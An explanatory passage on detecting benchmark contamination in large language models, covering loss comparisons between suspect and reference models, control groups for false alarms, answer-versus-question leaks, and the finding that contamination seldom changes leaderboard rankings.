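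Outsiders rarely have two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the leaked questions. The suspect model may be better than the reference model in general, which would lower its loss on unseen questions too. Suppose that on new, equally hard questions it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, while the reference model gives it 0.2. The suspect model's loss on those questions is then 0.69 lower. Its loss on the memorised question is 1.60 lower, leaving a difference of 0.91 that general ability does not explain. An investigator would average this difference over many old and new questions. They could check that the two sets are equally hard by testing models that finished training before either set was published.

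The investigator also needs to know how often the contamination test raises false alarms. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calibrates its measure on 74 versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned on a single benchmark. Some were trained on the original test questions, others on paraphrases of them, and a control group only on the benchmark's training questions. The control group is important because training on similar questions can lower a model's loss on the test questions without any leak.

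A low loss on a question's text doesn't show that the model saw the answer. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that separates leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. An investigator who suspects that the answers leaked should compute the loss or gradient on the answer given the question, and should also search the training data for the text if the data are public.

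*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found that, across 47 public models, contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts and seldom changed the models' ranking. So even a proven leak may not have changed which model scored highest.
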